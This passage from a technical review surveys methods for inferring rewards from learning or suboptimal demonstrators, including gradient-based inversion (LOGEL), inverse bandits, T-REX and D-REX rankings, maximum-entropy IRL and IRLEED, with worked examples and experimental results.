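In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer under weaker assumptions. Their first kind of learner only needs to have no regret, meaning that its average shortfall per step from the best fixed policy shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then work out the learner's best action by predicting that it will repeat its last action. But no algorithm can be guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards. The proof considers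 a learner that always takes the first action. This learner has no regret if only that action is rewarded, but also if all the actions are equally good, so the observer can never tell the two cases apart.

The second kind of learner chooses actions with Boltzmann probabilities based on its current estimates of their values, and these estimates converge to the true values. From this learner's actions, the observer can recover the sizes of the rewards. When there is only one state, the method counts how often the learner has taken each action and takes logarithms of the frequencies. If the learner's estimates improve fast enough and every action remains reasonably common, the average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps.

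This method counts actions and ignores their order, so the learning period adds error instead of information. Suppose that the learner in the one-state example chooses its first 100 actions by coin toss, then settles on probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The expected frequencies imply a reward difference of 0.89 after 1,000 steps and 0.99 after 10,000. Inverting the soft improvement gives exactly 1 from the change in policy, but only if the observer knows both policies and the learner follows the rule. Counting requires much less knowledge of how the learner learns, though it still needs β. With more than one state, it also recovers action values instead of rewards, so the observer has to separate an action's immediate reward from the value of what it leads to later.

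## Recovering a reward from a learner's gradient steps

Many learning agents improve in small steps, each changing the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return fastest. Ramponi and colleagues assume this kind of learner instead of one that follows soft policy improvement. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each step gives the observer linear equations for the weights, and one step can be enough to solve them. In practice, the observer must estimate almost everything in those equations, including the size of the learner's steps.

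### The policy gradient

Suppose a list of parameters θ defines the policy π. A robot in the two rooms might have one parameter for how readily it leaves the workshop and another for how readily it leaves the dock. The policy gradient lists the rates at which the expected return V changes with each parameter. The standard formula for it is an average over trajectories:

∇V(θ) = E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) Σ_{l≤t} ∇ ln π(a_l|s_l)].

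The term ∇ ln π(a_l|s_l) is the direction in parameter space that makes action a_l more likely in state s_l, so each reward moves the parameters towards making the actions that came before it more likely. The learner adds α∇V(θ) to its parameters, where α is the learning rate.

With a reward of w·φ(s, a), the expected return is w·μ(θ), where μ(θ) are the policy's feature expectations. Its gradient is J(θ)w. The Jacobian J has a row for each parameter and a column for each feature, and each entry is the rate at which one feature expectation changes with one parameter. The change in the parameters at step t is therefore

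Δ_t = θ_{t+1} − θ_t = α_t J_t w.

The observer can calculate J_t without knowing the reward, by putting each feature in the place of R in the formula for the gradient. Only w is then unknown. Because real estimates contain errors, Ramponi and colleagues choose the w that minimises Σ‖Δ_t − α_t J_t w‖² over all the observed steps. This is ordinary least squares, and the solution is

ŵ = (Σ α_t² J_tᵀJ_t)⁻¹ Σ α_t J_tᵀΔ_t.

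Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the rows of the Jacobian are (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), and the parameters change by (0.12, 0.04). Dividing the change by 0.1 gives a gradient of (1.2, 0.4). The second row gives w₂ = 0.4, and the first gives w₁ + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, so w₁ = 1.0.

### When the steps don't determine the weights

The inverse in the solution exists only if every nonzero set of weights would have produced a nonzero gradient in at least one observed step. A single step can't meet this condition if there are more features than parameters. A learner that has stopped at an optimum doesn't meet it either, because the true weights give a gradient of zero there.

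More gradient steps don't always help identify the reward. If the robot adjusts only how readily it leaves the workshop, and never leaves the dock, its expected time in the dock is always nine times its expected number of moves, as it was for the expert (9 and 1) and the ditherer (8.18 and 0.91). A reward of 1 for each step in the dock therefore produces the same gradients throughout learning as a reward of 9 for each move. A robot that sometimes left the dock would resolve this shaping ambiguity, because leaving adds a move but reduces the time in the dock.

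When the inverse doesn't exist or is unstable, Ramponi and colleagues add a penalty λ‖w‖² to the fit, which always gives a unique answer. With a small λ, the answer for this robot is about 0.99 for the dock and 0.11 for moving. But the penalty yields those weights because they are the smallest that fit the data, and the other candidates fit equally well.

### Unknown learning rates

If an observer assumes a learning rate of 0.2 in the worked step when the true rate was 0.1, they get weights of (0.5, 0.2). Both weights are half their true size, so the recovered reward still ranks all policies correctly.

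A learning rate that varies without the observer's knowledge does more harm. Suppose a second step has Jacobian rows (0, 0) and (0, 2), so it carries information only about feature 2, and the learner uses a learning rate of 0.3 for it. The parameters change by (0, 0.24). An observer who assumes a rate of 0.1 for both steps attributes the larger change to a stronger preference, fits weights of (0.68, 1.04), and wrongly concludes that feature 2 matters more than feature 1.

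The observer can estimate the rates along with the weights. For given weights, the best rate for each step is

α_t = max(ε, (J_t w)ᵀΔ_t / ‖J_t w‖²),

where ε is a small positive number that prevents the learner from appearing to move away from its goal. Alternating between this formula and the least-squares solution recovers the correct ratio of 1 to 0.4 in the example, because the first step determines the ratio by itself and the second rate is free to adjust.

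Allowing each step its own unknown learning rate leaves less information for determining the reward weights. If one step involved only feature 1 and another only feature 2, knowing the rates would be enough to determine both weights, but without them any two weights with the right signs would fit.

### Working from trajectories

The full method, LOGEL (Learning Observing a Gradient not-Expert Learner), starts from a separate batch of trajectories for each of the learner's policies:

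1. Fit policy parameters to each batch by maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions, and subtract consecutive estimates to get each Δ_t.
2. Estimate each Jacobian from the same batch, using a standard policy-gradient estimator.
3. Alternate between the formulas for the weights and the learning rates until they settle.

Ramponi and colleagues considered fitting everything at once by maximum likelihood, but with m steps this would require derivatives of the return up to order m.

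LOGEL avoids the coverage problem of other batch methods because each Jacobian describes the policy that produced the batch. It also doesn't need the transition probabilities. But it needs a good list of features, whereas the soft-improvement formula works for any reward.

### How much data it needs

Suppose the observer knows the learner's parameters and learning rates, and estimates each Jacobian from n trajectories. With d parameters, q features and m learning steps, Ramponi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the weights is at most of order

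(M/λ) · √(dq ln(2/δ)/(2n)) · (√(ln(dq)/m) + √(dq)).

M bounds the Jacobians, δ is part of the allowed probability of failure, and λ is a lower bound on how strongly the steps constrain the least-constrained combination of weights. More trajectories shrink the whole bound, but more steps shrink only the first term in the last bracket. With five parameters and five features, and ignoring the constants, going from one step to ten lowers the bound by 18 per cent, while ten times as many trajectories lower it by 68 per cent. The remaining term reflects a bias from errors in the Jacobians, which more steps don't remove.

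A second theorem allows for errors in the fitted policy parameters. It covers one step by a learner whose actions follow a normal distribution with a mean linear in the state features. The error again shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Neither theorem covers estimated learning rates, and both assume the learner takes exact gradient steps, although most learners estimate their gradients from samples.

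### Experiments with gradient learners and others

The first test used a grid with five regions, whose rewards were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The learner followed estimated policy gradients, and the observer knew its parameters. With one learning step, the recovered weights approached the true ones as the number of trajectories grew from 5 to 50. With only five trajectories of 20 moves each, watching between 2 and 10 learning steps made up for the noise. The bias in the theorem had no visible effect.

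In the second test, the observer had to estimate the learner's parameters. Sivakumar and colleagues describe the LOGEL experiments as assuming known parameters, which is true only of the first test. The learners used policy gradients, Q-learning, soft policy improvement and soft value iteration. LOGEL recovered a good reward from all four, including the policy-gradient learner on which the method of Jacq and colleagues failed. Ramponi and colleagues cite theoretical links between Q-learning and policy gradients, which may explain why the assumption of gradient steps isn't too far wrong for the other learners. Estimating the learning rates also helps, since the fit then needs only the direction of each change to be roughly right.

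The tests on Reacher and Hopper were harder because the learner used PPO, which violates the gradient assumption. The observer trained a new agent on the recovered reward for up to a million steps, starting from the learner's initial policy. The features for Reacher were 26 functions of the distance to the target and the squared size of the action.

| Method | Reacher | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| LOGEL | Good reward, but slower learning | Good reward |
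| Jacq and colleagues' method | Useful reward | Failed |
| T-REX, with later trajectories ranked higher | Failed | Good reward |

Ramponi and colleagues argue that their features also cannot express the true reward exactly, which makes the test harder. This argument is less convincing for Hopper, where LOGEL's two hand-picked features nearly match the standard reward, which combines forward speed, a penalty on the squared size of the action and a constant bonus for staying upright.

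The last experiment, which Ramponi and colleagues call preliminary, simulated a car joining a busier road at a junction. The driver followed rules with adjustable thresholds, and its policy was not differentiable. The observer approximated this policy with a linear model and watched ten updates.

| Feature | True weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 0.0017 | 0.0401 |
| Jerk | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |
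| Harsh slowing | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
| Crash | 0.9980 | 0.9424 |

(The weights are penalties, scaled to add up to 1.)

The true and recovered weights both make crashing by far the worst outcome, and Ramponi and colleagues call the two sets quite similar, but the trade-offs between crashing and delay are very different. A crash is as bad as nearly 600 time steps of delay under the true weights, but only about 24 under the recovered weights. A car trained on the recovered reward could accept a much higher risk of crashing to save time.

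### Dropping the linear reward

Sivakumar and colleagues also assume a gradient learner, but represent the reward with a neural network. They train the network so that the reward at the next state, multiplied by the gradient of the policy, matches the change in the fitted parameters. Their learner has a small, known learning rate. If the rate is constant, knowing it matters little, because an error would only rescale the reward, which they normalise anyway. The rate must be small because the method pools B trajectories at a time, and these must come from nearly the same policy.

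They prove a bound on the error from pooling. If consecutive policies differ by at most ε in any state, and each trajectory has T steps, the average squared error of the fitted policy is at most

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²,

where |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. Pooling reduces the middle term and increases the others, so an intermediate B is best. In their experiment, B was 15 and γ was 0.999, which makes the first term about 56,000ε. The squared error can never exceed 1, so the bound says nothing unless consecutive policies differ by less than about 0.00002. It explains the trade-off but doesn't justify the chosen value of B.

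The experiment used a seven-by-seven grid with a reward of 20 at the goal and penalties of 2 to 5 elsewhere. The learner used a network with two layers and 16 hidden nodes, and produced 5,000 trajectories of 15 steps. The observer didn't always use the same network to fit the policies.

| Agent trained on | Observer's policy network | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | 57.5 ± 4.2 |
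| Recovered reward | 2 layers, 16 nodes | 57.8 ± 0.9 |
| Recovered reward | 2 layers, 8 nodes | 57.9 ± 1.2 |
| Recovered reward | 2 layers, 32 nodes | 46.9 ± 3.9 |
| Recovered reward | 3 layers, 16 nodes | 52.2 ± 3.0 |

Training with the recovered reward worked as well as training with the true one when the observer's network matched the learner's, and using a smaller network did not worsen the result. The poor result with 32 nodes matters more, because a real observer seldom knows the learner's architecture. The first 750 trajectories were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward, but the estimates were least certain in places the learner rarely visited, such as the bottom left corner.

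Krishnamurthy and Yin (2020), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, estimate the expected reward R(θ) directly as a function of the learner's parameters, without modeling the reward of individual states. The learner could be an adversary's sensor that is still learning its sensing strategy, an example from Krishnamurthy (2025), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. The observer sees the parameters that several learners try, along with noisy gradients, and runs a random walk through the parameter space that drifts along the gradient with added noise. In the long run, the walk visits each θ with a frequency proportional to exp(R(θ)), so the logarithm of the frequency gives R(θ) up to a constant. *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive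 Langevin Dynamics* (2023) adds guarantees for walks of limited length.

The walk needs gradients at points the learners never visited. The original method averages gradients from nearby points, which works slowly where there are few nearby points. *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy and Snow, 2026) rewrites the missing gradient as a ratio of two averages over all the recorded trajectories. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of trajectories, but the observer must also know second derivatives of the learner's objective along each trajectory.

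These methods need no features, but R(θ) is the value of a whole policy in one environment. If the door to the dock jammed, the observer would know which policy parameters had worked before, but not what the robot was rewarded for.

### Learners choosing between slot machines

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem with one state and several actions, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. An expert always pulls the best arm, so optimal behaviour is especially uninformative here. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) defined the inverse bandit problem, which is to infer the rewards, without seeing them, from the actions of someone who is still learning them.

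In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) show that one sequence of actions can reveal each arm's gap, meaning how much worse it is than the best arm, if the observer knows the learner's algorithm. In successive arm elimination, for example, the learner pulls all the surviving arms in turn. After t pulls of each, it drops any arm whose average reward is at least 2C below the highest, where C = √(2 ln T / t) and T is the total number of rounds. The learner therefore drops an arm when 2C is about equal to the arm's gap, so the observer can estimate the gap from when the arm was dropped. With T = 10,000, an arm dropped after 200 pulls has an estimated gap of 0.61, and one dropped after 800 pulls has an estimated gap of 0.30.

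The same idea works for upper-confidence-bound learners, which pull the arm with the highest average reward plus exploration bonus. When such a learner switches between two arms, their sums are nearly equal, so the observer can infer the difference in average reward from the difference in bonuses. If the observer doesn't know the constants in the bonuses, all the estimated differences are wrong by the same factor, much as they are when the learning rate is misstated.

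Knowing that a learner does well in the long run isn't enough to recover its reward function. An explore-then-commit learner pulls arms at random for a fixed period and then always chooses the one that looked best. Its regret per round shrinks to zero, but its actions reveal only which arm it settled on. Counting pulls also fails for better algorithms, because the error in the estimated gap between the arms' rewards doesn't shrink as the recording gets longer.

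Guo and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, the worst-case error in estimating an arm's reward is at least 1/(16√n), where n is the arm's expected number of pulls. Their estimators match this limit up to a logarithmic factor. Good learners pull bad arms only about ln T times in T rounds, so going from 1,000 rounds to a million doubles ln T and lowers the limit for those arms by only 29 per cent. In simulations with two arms, the mean squared error was roughly inversely proportional to the learner's regret, so worse learners gave more accurate estimates. The estimates also improved with longer recordings in a simulated search among 20 battery-charging protocols, based partly on real lifetime data.

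In *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*, Guha, James and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to large sets of actions whose rewards depend linearly on their features. They again use a single sequence from a known elimination algorithm, and they test the method on simulated data and on a demonstration built from film ratings.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, relax the requirement to know the algorithm, but aim to recover the learner's current beliefs about the arms, which may be wrong. In their reference model, the learner pulls arm a with probability v((m_a − κ)/σ_a), where m_a is the learner's estimate of the arm's reward, σ_a is its uncertainty, v is a known increasing function, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under their assumptions, σ_a depends only on the prior, the noise in the rewards and the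 number of pulls, so an observer who knows the first two can calculate it. Inverting v and multiplying by σ_a gives m_a − κ for each arm, and subtracting these values removes κ and leaves the differences between the learner's estimates.

The inversion becomes unstable as the learner settles. Take two arms with σ = 0.2, and let v be the cumulative normal distribution. If the learner chooses the better arm 80 per cent of the time, the believed gap between the arms is 0.34, and an error of half a percentage point in that frequency changes the gap by 0.007. At 99 per cent, the gap is 0.93 and the same error can change it by 0.10.

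Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner pulls an arm other than the one it eventually settles on, and both arms have a probability above some threshold. They simulated four arms with average rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Three randomised algorithms outside the reference family gave errors that were bounded but not zero, even though the observer had their exact probabilities. The threshold was 40 per cent, so the test covered only rounds in which the learner split most of its probability almost evenly between two arms. Their overall error measure also counts every excluded round as zero, so it falls as the learner settles on one arm, even if the inversion gets no better. They also report the error on the included rounds, which levelled off instead.

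### Training checkpoints

Developers often save checkpoints, copies of a neural network's parameters at intervals during training. An observer with these checkpoints could skip fitting policies to trajectories. But the optimiser may not follow the plain gradient. Adam, a common choice, scales the step for each parameter separately, and its first step moves every parameter by about the same amount. In the worked example, the change would be (0.1, 0.1) instead of (0.12, 0.04), and least squares would return weights of (0.5, 1.0), reversing the two features' order of importance. Estimating one learning rate per step can't correct this.

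*Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses checkpoints without inverting a gradient. It takes a language model fine-tuned on demonstrations and defines the reward for each token, or piece of text, as its log-probability under the final model minus its log-probability under an earlier checkpoint. Log-probabilities alone are never positive, so an agent trained on them can get a higher total reward by ending its text early. Subtracting the checkpoint's value reduces this bias and makes training more stable. The justification comes from soft optimality and reward shaping, so it doesn't depend on the optimiser.

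If the aim is only to reproduce the trained model, the reward may be unnecessary. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) starts from the original model and fits it to the responses saved during a reinforcement learning run, without using rewards. Training on the batches of responses in their original order can recover the model's performance throughout the run, while repeating a few of the last batches targets only its final performance. The result is a policy, so anyone who wanted to train a different model for the same goal would still have to infer the reward.

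## Using rankings or estimated skill when no learning history exists

Many recordings come from demonstrators who aren't improving, or were made in an order nobody noted. The observer then needs other evidence about which behaviour is better. It can ask someone to rank the recordings, or produce worse behaviour on purpose and compare it with the original. If neither is possible, the observer can try to estimate each demonstrator's skill together with the reward.

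### The ranking likelihood

People who play a video game badly can often still tell which of two games went better. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, learns from such judgements. Given trajectories ordered from worst to best, it looks for a reward that gives the better ones higher totals. The probability that trajectory j ranks above trajectory i is

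P(j above i) = exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j))),

where R is the sum of the learned rewards along a trajectory. Only the difference between the totals matters. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. T-REX chooses the reward that makes the stated ranking most probable. The formula resembles Boltzmann rationality, but it models the person doing the ranking, so the demonstrator can behave in any way at all.

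Suppose a delivery robot makes three runs, and its owner ranks C above B and B above A.

| Run | Parcels delivered | Bumps into furniture |
|---|---|---|
| A (worst) | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C (best) | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the reward for a parcel and b the reward for a bump. B ranks above A only if p + b > 2p + 4b, which means p + 3b < 0. C ranks above B only if 2p + b > 0. Together these conditions require p to be positive and the penalty for a bump to be between a third of p and twice p. The ranking therefore rules out the zero reward, every reward that gives no weight to bumps or to parcels, and every reward in which b is positive. If we draw (p, b) as an arrow, the ranking rules out seven eighths of its possible directions.

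Without a limit on the weights, the likelihood has no maximum, because doubling any weights that fit the ranking makes the ranking more probable. If the sizes of the two weights must add up to 1, the most likely values are 0.48 for a parcel and −0.52 for a bump, so one bump cancels the reward from 1.1 parcels. The model then gives B a 75 per cent chance of ranking above A, and C a 61 per cent chance of ranking above B. If the sizes may add up to 10, one bump cancels the reward from only 0.76 parcels. The ranking restricts this number of parcels to a range, and the limit on the weights determines the value within that range.

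### When the reward extends to better behaviour

A new run, D, delivers five parcels with two bumps. Every reward that fits the ranking puts D above C. Another run, E, delivers five parcels with four bumps, and is better than C only if a bump subtracts less reward than a parcel adds. The two fits above differ on this.

If the reward is linear in the features, the ranking determines that a new run is better exactly when the run's advantage is a sum of advantages already ranked, each multiplied by a non-negative number. D's advantage over C, two parcels and no extra bumps, is 0.4 times B's advantage over A plus 1.2 times C's over B. E's advantage can't be written this way, so the ranking doesn't determine how E compares.

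Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) give a condition for beating the demonstrator in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. Let e be the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and d the largest difference between the new policy's feature expectations and those of the best policy. The new policy is sure to beat the demonstrator if the demonstrator's sub-optimality gap exceeds

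d + 2e/(1 − γ).

In the workshop example, the robot had a gap of 0.82 with γ = 0.9, so e must be below 0.041 even if d is zero. This condition is stricter than necessary, since a reward of 0.5 for the dock instead of 1 has an error of 0.5 but leads to the same best policy. Checking the condition also requires the true reward.

Brown and colleagues also estimate that each random comparison eliminates about half of the remaining wrong reward functions, so seven comparisons would eliminate 99 per cent. However, comparisons between similar runs by one demonstrator are not random and may eliminate far fewer.

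### Training T-REX

T-REX replaces the two weights with a neural network that assigns a reward to each state. Training takes four steps:

1. Pick two ranked trajectories at random and cut a snippet from each, usually of 50 to 100 steps.
2. Add up the network's rewards over each snippet.
3. Adjust the network to make the snippet from the better trajectory more likely to win, and repeat over thousands of pairs.
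4. Freeze the reward and train an agent on it by reinforcement learning.

Cutting a dozen trajectories into snippets produces thousands of training examples, but some of the labels are wrong because a good trajectory can contain a bad stretch. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues started the better trajectory's snippet no earlier than the worse one's, which makes the network more likely to reward progress. They also removed the score from the network's input. The method doesn't use recorded actions, and it doesn't need access to the environment until step 4.

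The demonstrations came from partly trained agents, ranked by their true scores.

| Task | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah, worst demonstrations | 12.5 | 46.9 |
| Ant, better demonstrations | 54.6 | 7.3 |

(Atari results are the best of three training runs. The last two rows are distances travelled.)

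T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of the eight Atari games. The HalfCheetah result is more informative about extrapolation because it can be compared with that of an agent trained on the true reward, which travelled 199. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes ranking methods as assuming that the data already contains near-optimal behaviour. T-REX evidently doesn't need such behaviour to improve on the demonstrator, though it remained far from the best possible result. The Q\*bert score is weaker evidence because the learned reward matched the true scores poorly, and the agent did well by finding a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained.

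Rankings don't have to be perfect. On Hopper, T-REX tolerated errors in about 15 per cent of pairs. When crowd workers ranked the Atari games, they agreed with the true order on 59 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five of the eight. Ordering the robot demonstrations by when the learner produced them worked about as well as true rankings in most cases, but that requires a learning history.

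### Making a ranking with noise

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward EXtrapolation), by Brown, Goo and Niekum, needs no human ranking. It clones the demonstrator's policy and runs the clone at increasing noise levels ε, where ε is the probability of taking a random action. D-REX ranks the less noisy runs higher, uses T-REX to learn a reward from this ranking, and trains an agent on that reward.

This works well for the ditherer. Noise makes no difference in the workshop, where the robot already chooses its action by coin toss, but it makes the robot leave the dock, so its return falls from 8.18 to 4.5 as ε rises to 1. The less noisy runs spend more time in the dock, so the learned reward is higher there, and an agent trained on it goes straight to the dock and gets a return of 9.

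The robot that never tries the door gives the opposite result. Noise pushes it out of the workshop and raises its return from 0 to 4.5. But D-REX still ranks the noise-free runs highest, so it learns to reward staying in the workshop.

Brown and colleagues derive a formula that shows when this happens. Suppose the clone picks the best of n actions with probability q in every state. Its rate of mistakes is

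(1 − q)(1 − ε) + ε(1 − 1/n).

The chance of a mistake goes from 1 − q to 1 − 1/n as the noise increases, so noise is harmful only if the clone is right more often than a random policy, meaning q exceeds 1/n. With four actions, a clone that is right 10 per cent of the time makes fewer mistakes as noise is added. The formula gives all mistakes equal weight and does not account for one mistake leading to another. In practice a little noise can also help a decent clone. Noise-free clones often got stuck in Atari games, for example by failing to launch a new ball in Breakout, so the lowest noise level in those tests was 2 per cent.

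D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. It scored 973 on HalfCheetah, against 188 for the demonstration, but only −9.5 on Pong, against 14. The Atari rewards were always positive, and Kostrikov and colleagues had shown that such rewards encourage an agent to prolong the episode. Brown and colleagues therefore tested a constant reward of 1 per step. This reward beat D-REX on Pong. It also beat the best demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so survival alone was enough on three of the six Atari games where D-REX succeeded. But it scored 0 on Enduro and 1 on Seaquest, where D-REX scored 248 and 801, so D-REX had learned more than survival.

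The engineers also added four runs per game in which the agent did nothing, and ranked these runs last. Without them, the trained agent sometimes sat at the start screen and collected small rewards.

### What later tests found

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, measured how noise affected trained agents on ten tasks. Performance usually fell along an S-shaped curve, with the drop at a different noise level in each task. D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, so it treats levels of 0, 1 and 100 per cent the same as levels of 0, 50 and 100. Chen and colleagues prove that its loss puts the middle trajectory's total reward halfway between the other two. The proof assumes that the totals can vary independently, but trajectories usually share features, which makes their totals depend on each other. In the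 parcel example, the totals for A and C are −1.14 and 0.38, and B's is −0.05, well above the midpoint of −0.38.

Their alternative, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), first learns a reward and a policy with a version of AIRL that adds noise during training. It then runs the policy at various noise levels, fits an S-shaped curve to the total reward at each level as measured by the first reward, and trains a second reward to reproduce the curve.

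| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

These are large improvements, but for both methods Chen and colleagues trained on whichever of five learned rewards best matched the true one, a choice that a user without the true reward couldn't make. SSRR has the same problem with very bad demonstrators, because the first reward, which AIRL learns, is designed to score the demonstrator's behavior highly.

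A more basic problem is that a reward learned from correct rankings can rank new pairs accurately and still train an agent poorly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gave the learner more than 52,000 correctly labelled pairs for each of three simulated robot tasks. For a robot that feeds a patient, the learned reward ranked 97.6 per cent of new pairs correctly, but an agent trained on it succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for an agent trained on the true reward. For a robot that scratches an itch, the success rate was 1 per cent with the learned reward and 97 per cent with the true reward.

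In the feeding task, nearly all the training runs approached the mouth from the front. A reward for moving the spoon further back therefore ranked them almost as well as a reward for moving it closer to the mouth, and the trained agent moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Run E showed the same problem, which arises because the optimiser searches for runs that the ranking didn't cover. Tien and colleagues chose tasks to demonstrate the failure, so their results don't show how common it is. *Imitating the Imperfect* objects that T-REX and D-REX both keep the reward fixed while the agent moves into unfamiliar states. Tien and colleagues recommend asking for new comparisons during training, which would address this, but someone has to be available to provide them.

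### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Without a ranking or a trustworthy way to make one, the observer needs a model of the demonstrators. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the most widely used one in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Like Abbeel and Ng, they match the demonstrator's feature expectations, but many different mixtures of trajectories do that. They choose the mixture with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the features require. If the environment is deterministic, the probability of a trajectory τ with feature counts f(τ) is then

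P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To find w, the algorithm starts with a guess and works backwards from the end of the task to get the probability of each action. It then works forwards to get the expected feature counts, and adds to w a multiple of the demonstrated counts minus the expected ones. It repeats this until the two match, which also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations.

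The maximum-entropy model differs from applying the Boltzmann rule to each action. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share their first road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann rule, applied to each action, gives one half to the route with its own first road and one quarter to each of the others.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS records and a map with over 300,000 road segments. The model's most likely route matched 78.8 per cent of the distance that drivers took, compared with 77.3 per cent for the Boltzmann rule and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route. The improvement is modest, and the test measured how well the model predicts drivers' routes rather than whether it can drive better than they do.

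Matching averages can also fail to reveal what a poor demonstrator wants. Suppose A, B and C are the only possible parcel runs, and the robot makes each once. Zero weights make all three equally likely and match the averages exactly, so the inferred reward ignores both parcels and bumps. The owner's ranking of the same three runs ruled out such a reward.

### Estimating each demonstrator's bias and noise

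Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) extend the maximum-entropy model to several demonstrators in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. Their method, IRLEED, assumes that all the demonstrators share a reward with weights w, but that demonstrator i acts on a distorted version, w + ε_i. The demonstrator chooses actions with probability

π_i(a|s) ∝ exp(β_i Q_i(s, a)),

where Q_i is the soft action value under the distorted reward. The bias ε_i describes what the demonstrator gets wrong about the goal, and the precision β_i describes how consistently the demonstrator acts on it. A precision of zero means random behaviour.

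Let g_i be the feature counts in demonstrator i's recordings minus the counts that the current model of i predicts. Each round computes all the modelled policies and then makes three adjustments, each scaled by a learning rate:

- The common weights w change by the sum of β_i g_i over all demonstrators, so precise demonstrators have more influence.
- Each bias ε_i changes by β_i g_i.
- Each precision β_i changes by (w + ε_i)·g_i. It falls if the modelled policy earns more than the real demonstrator under the distorted reward.

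With every bias fixed at 0 and every precision at 1, this is ordinary maximum-entropy learning.

The recordings can determine only the product β_i(w + ε_i), so the data could be fitted equally well by setting the common reward to zero and attributing each demonstrator's behaviour entirely to bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the best fit isn't unique, and they penalise large biases when they use neural networks. If all the precisions are 1, a squared penalty makes the common reward roughly the average of the rewards that the demonstrators seem to pursue. This is sensible if their biases cancel out, but if everyone undervalues safety, the common reward will also give it too little weight.

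In a simulated grid, IRLEED's policies earned on average 30.3 per cent more reward than those from maximum-entropy learning, across 121 combinations of bias and noise. These conditions suited IRLEED because the simulated demonstrators followed IRLEED's model and had random biases that averaged zero. The next test used two standard control tasks to compare IQ-Learn with a version of IRLEED built on it.

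| Demonstrators | Task | Average demonstrator | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and biased | Cartpole | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Noisy and biased | Lunar Lander | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Precise but biased | Cartpole | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Precise but biased | Lunar Lander | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

(A score of 1 equals the best demonstrator.)

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator in all four cases without knowing which demonstrator was best. Results with real people were weaker. On Space Invaders, IRLEED trained on a mixture of simulated and human play scored 910 points, which was more than IQ-Learn's 755 but less than the averages of the simulated expert (1,285) and the human players (1,801). Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered reward only in the grid world, and they don't guarantee that it is better than the reward recovered by ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement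 learning.

### What the user must supply

| Method | Ranking or noise model? | Other requirements | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REX | Ranking | Someone who can judge whole runs | The reward fails on unfamiliar behaviour |
| D-REX | Noise model | A demonstrator better than random, and an environment for running the clone | Noise improves the behaviour |
| Maximum entropy | Neither | Demonstrations that are good on average | The reward reproduces average mistakes |
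| IRLEED | Neither | A record of who produced each run | The demonstrators share a bias |

A ranking is probably the best of these options when someone can provide one, because only a ranking adds outside information about which runs are better. Rankings are harder to provide for long tasks. *SPLASH!* (2025), which still uses D-REX as its benchmark, points out that different sections of a long task are hard to compare.

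### Demonstrators with different strengths

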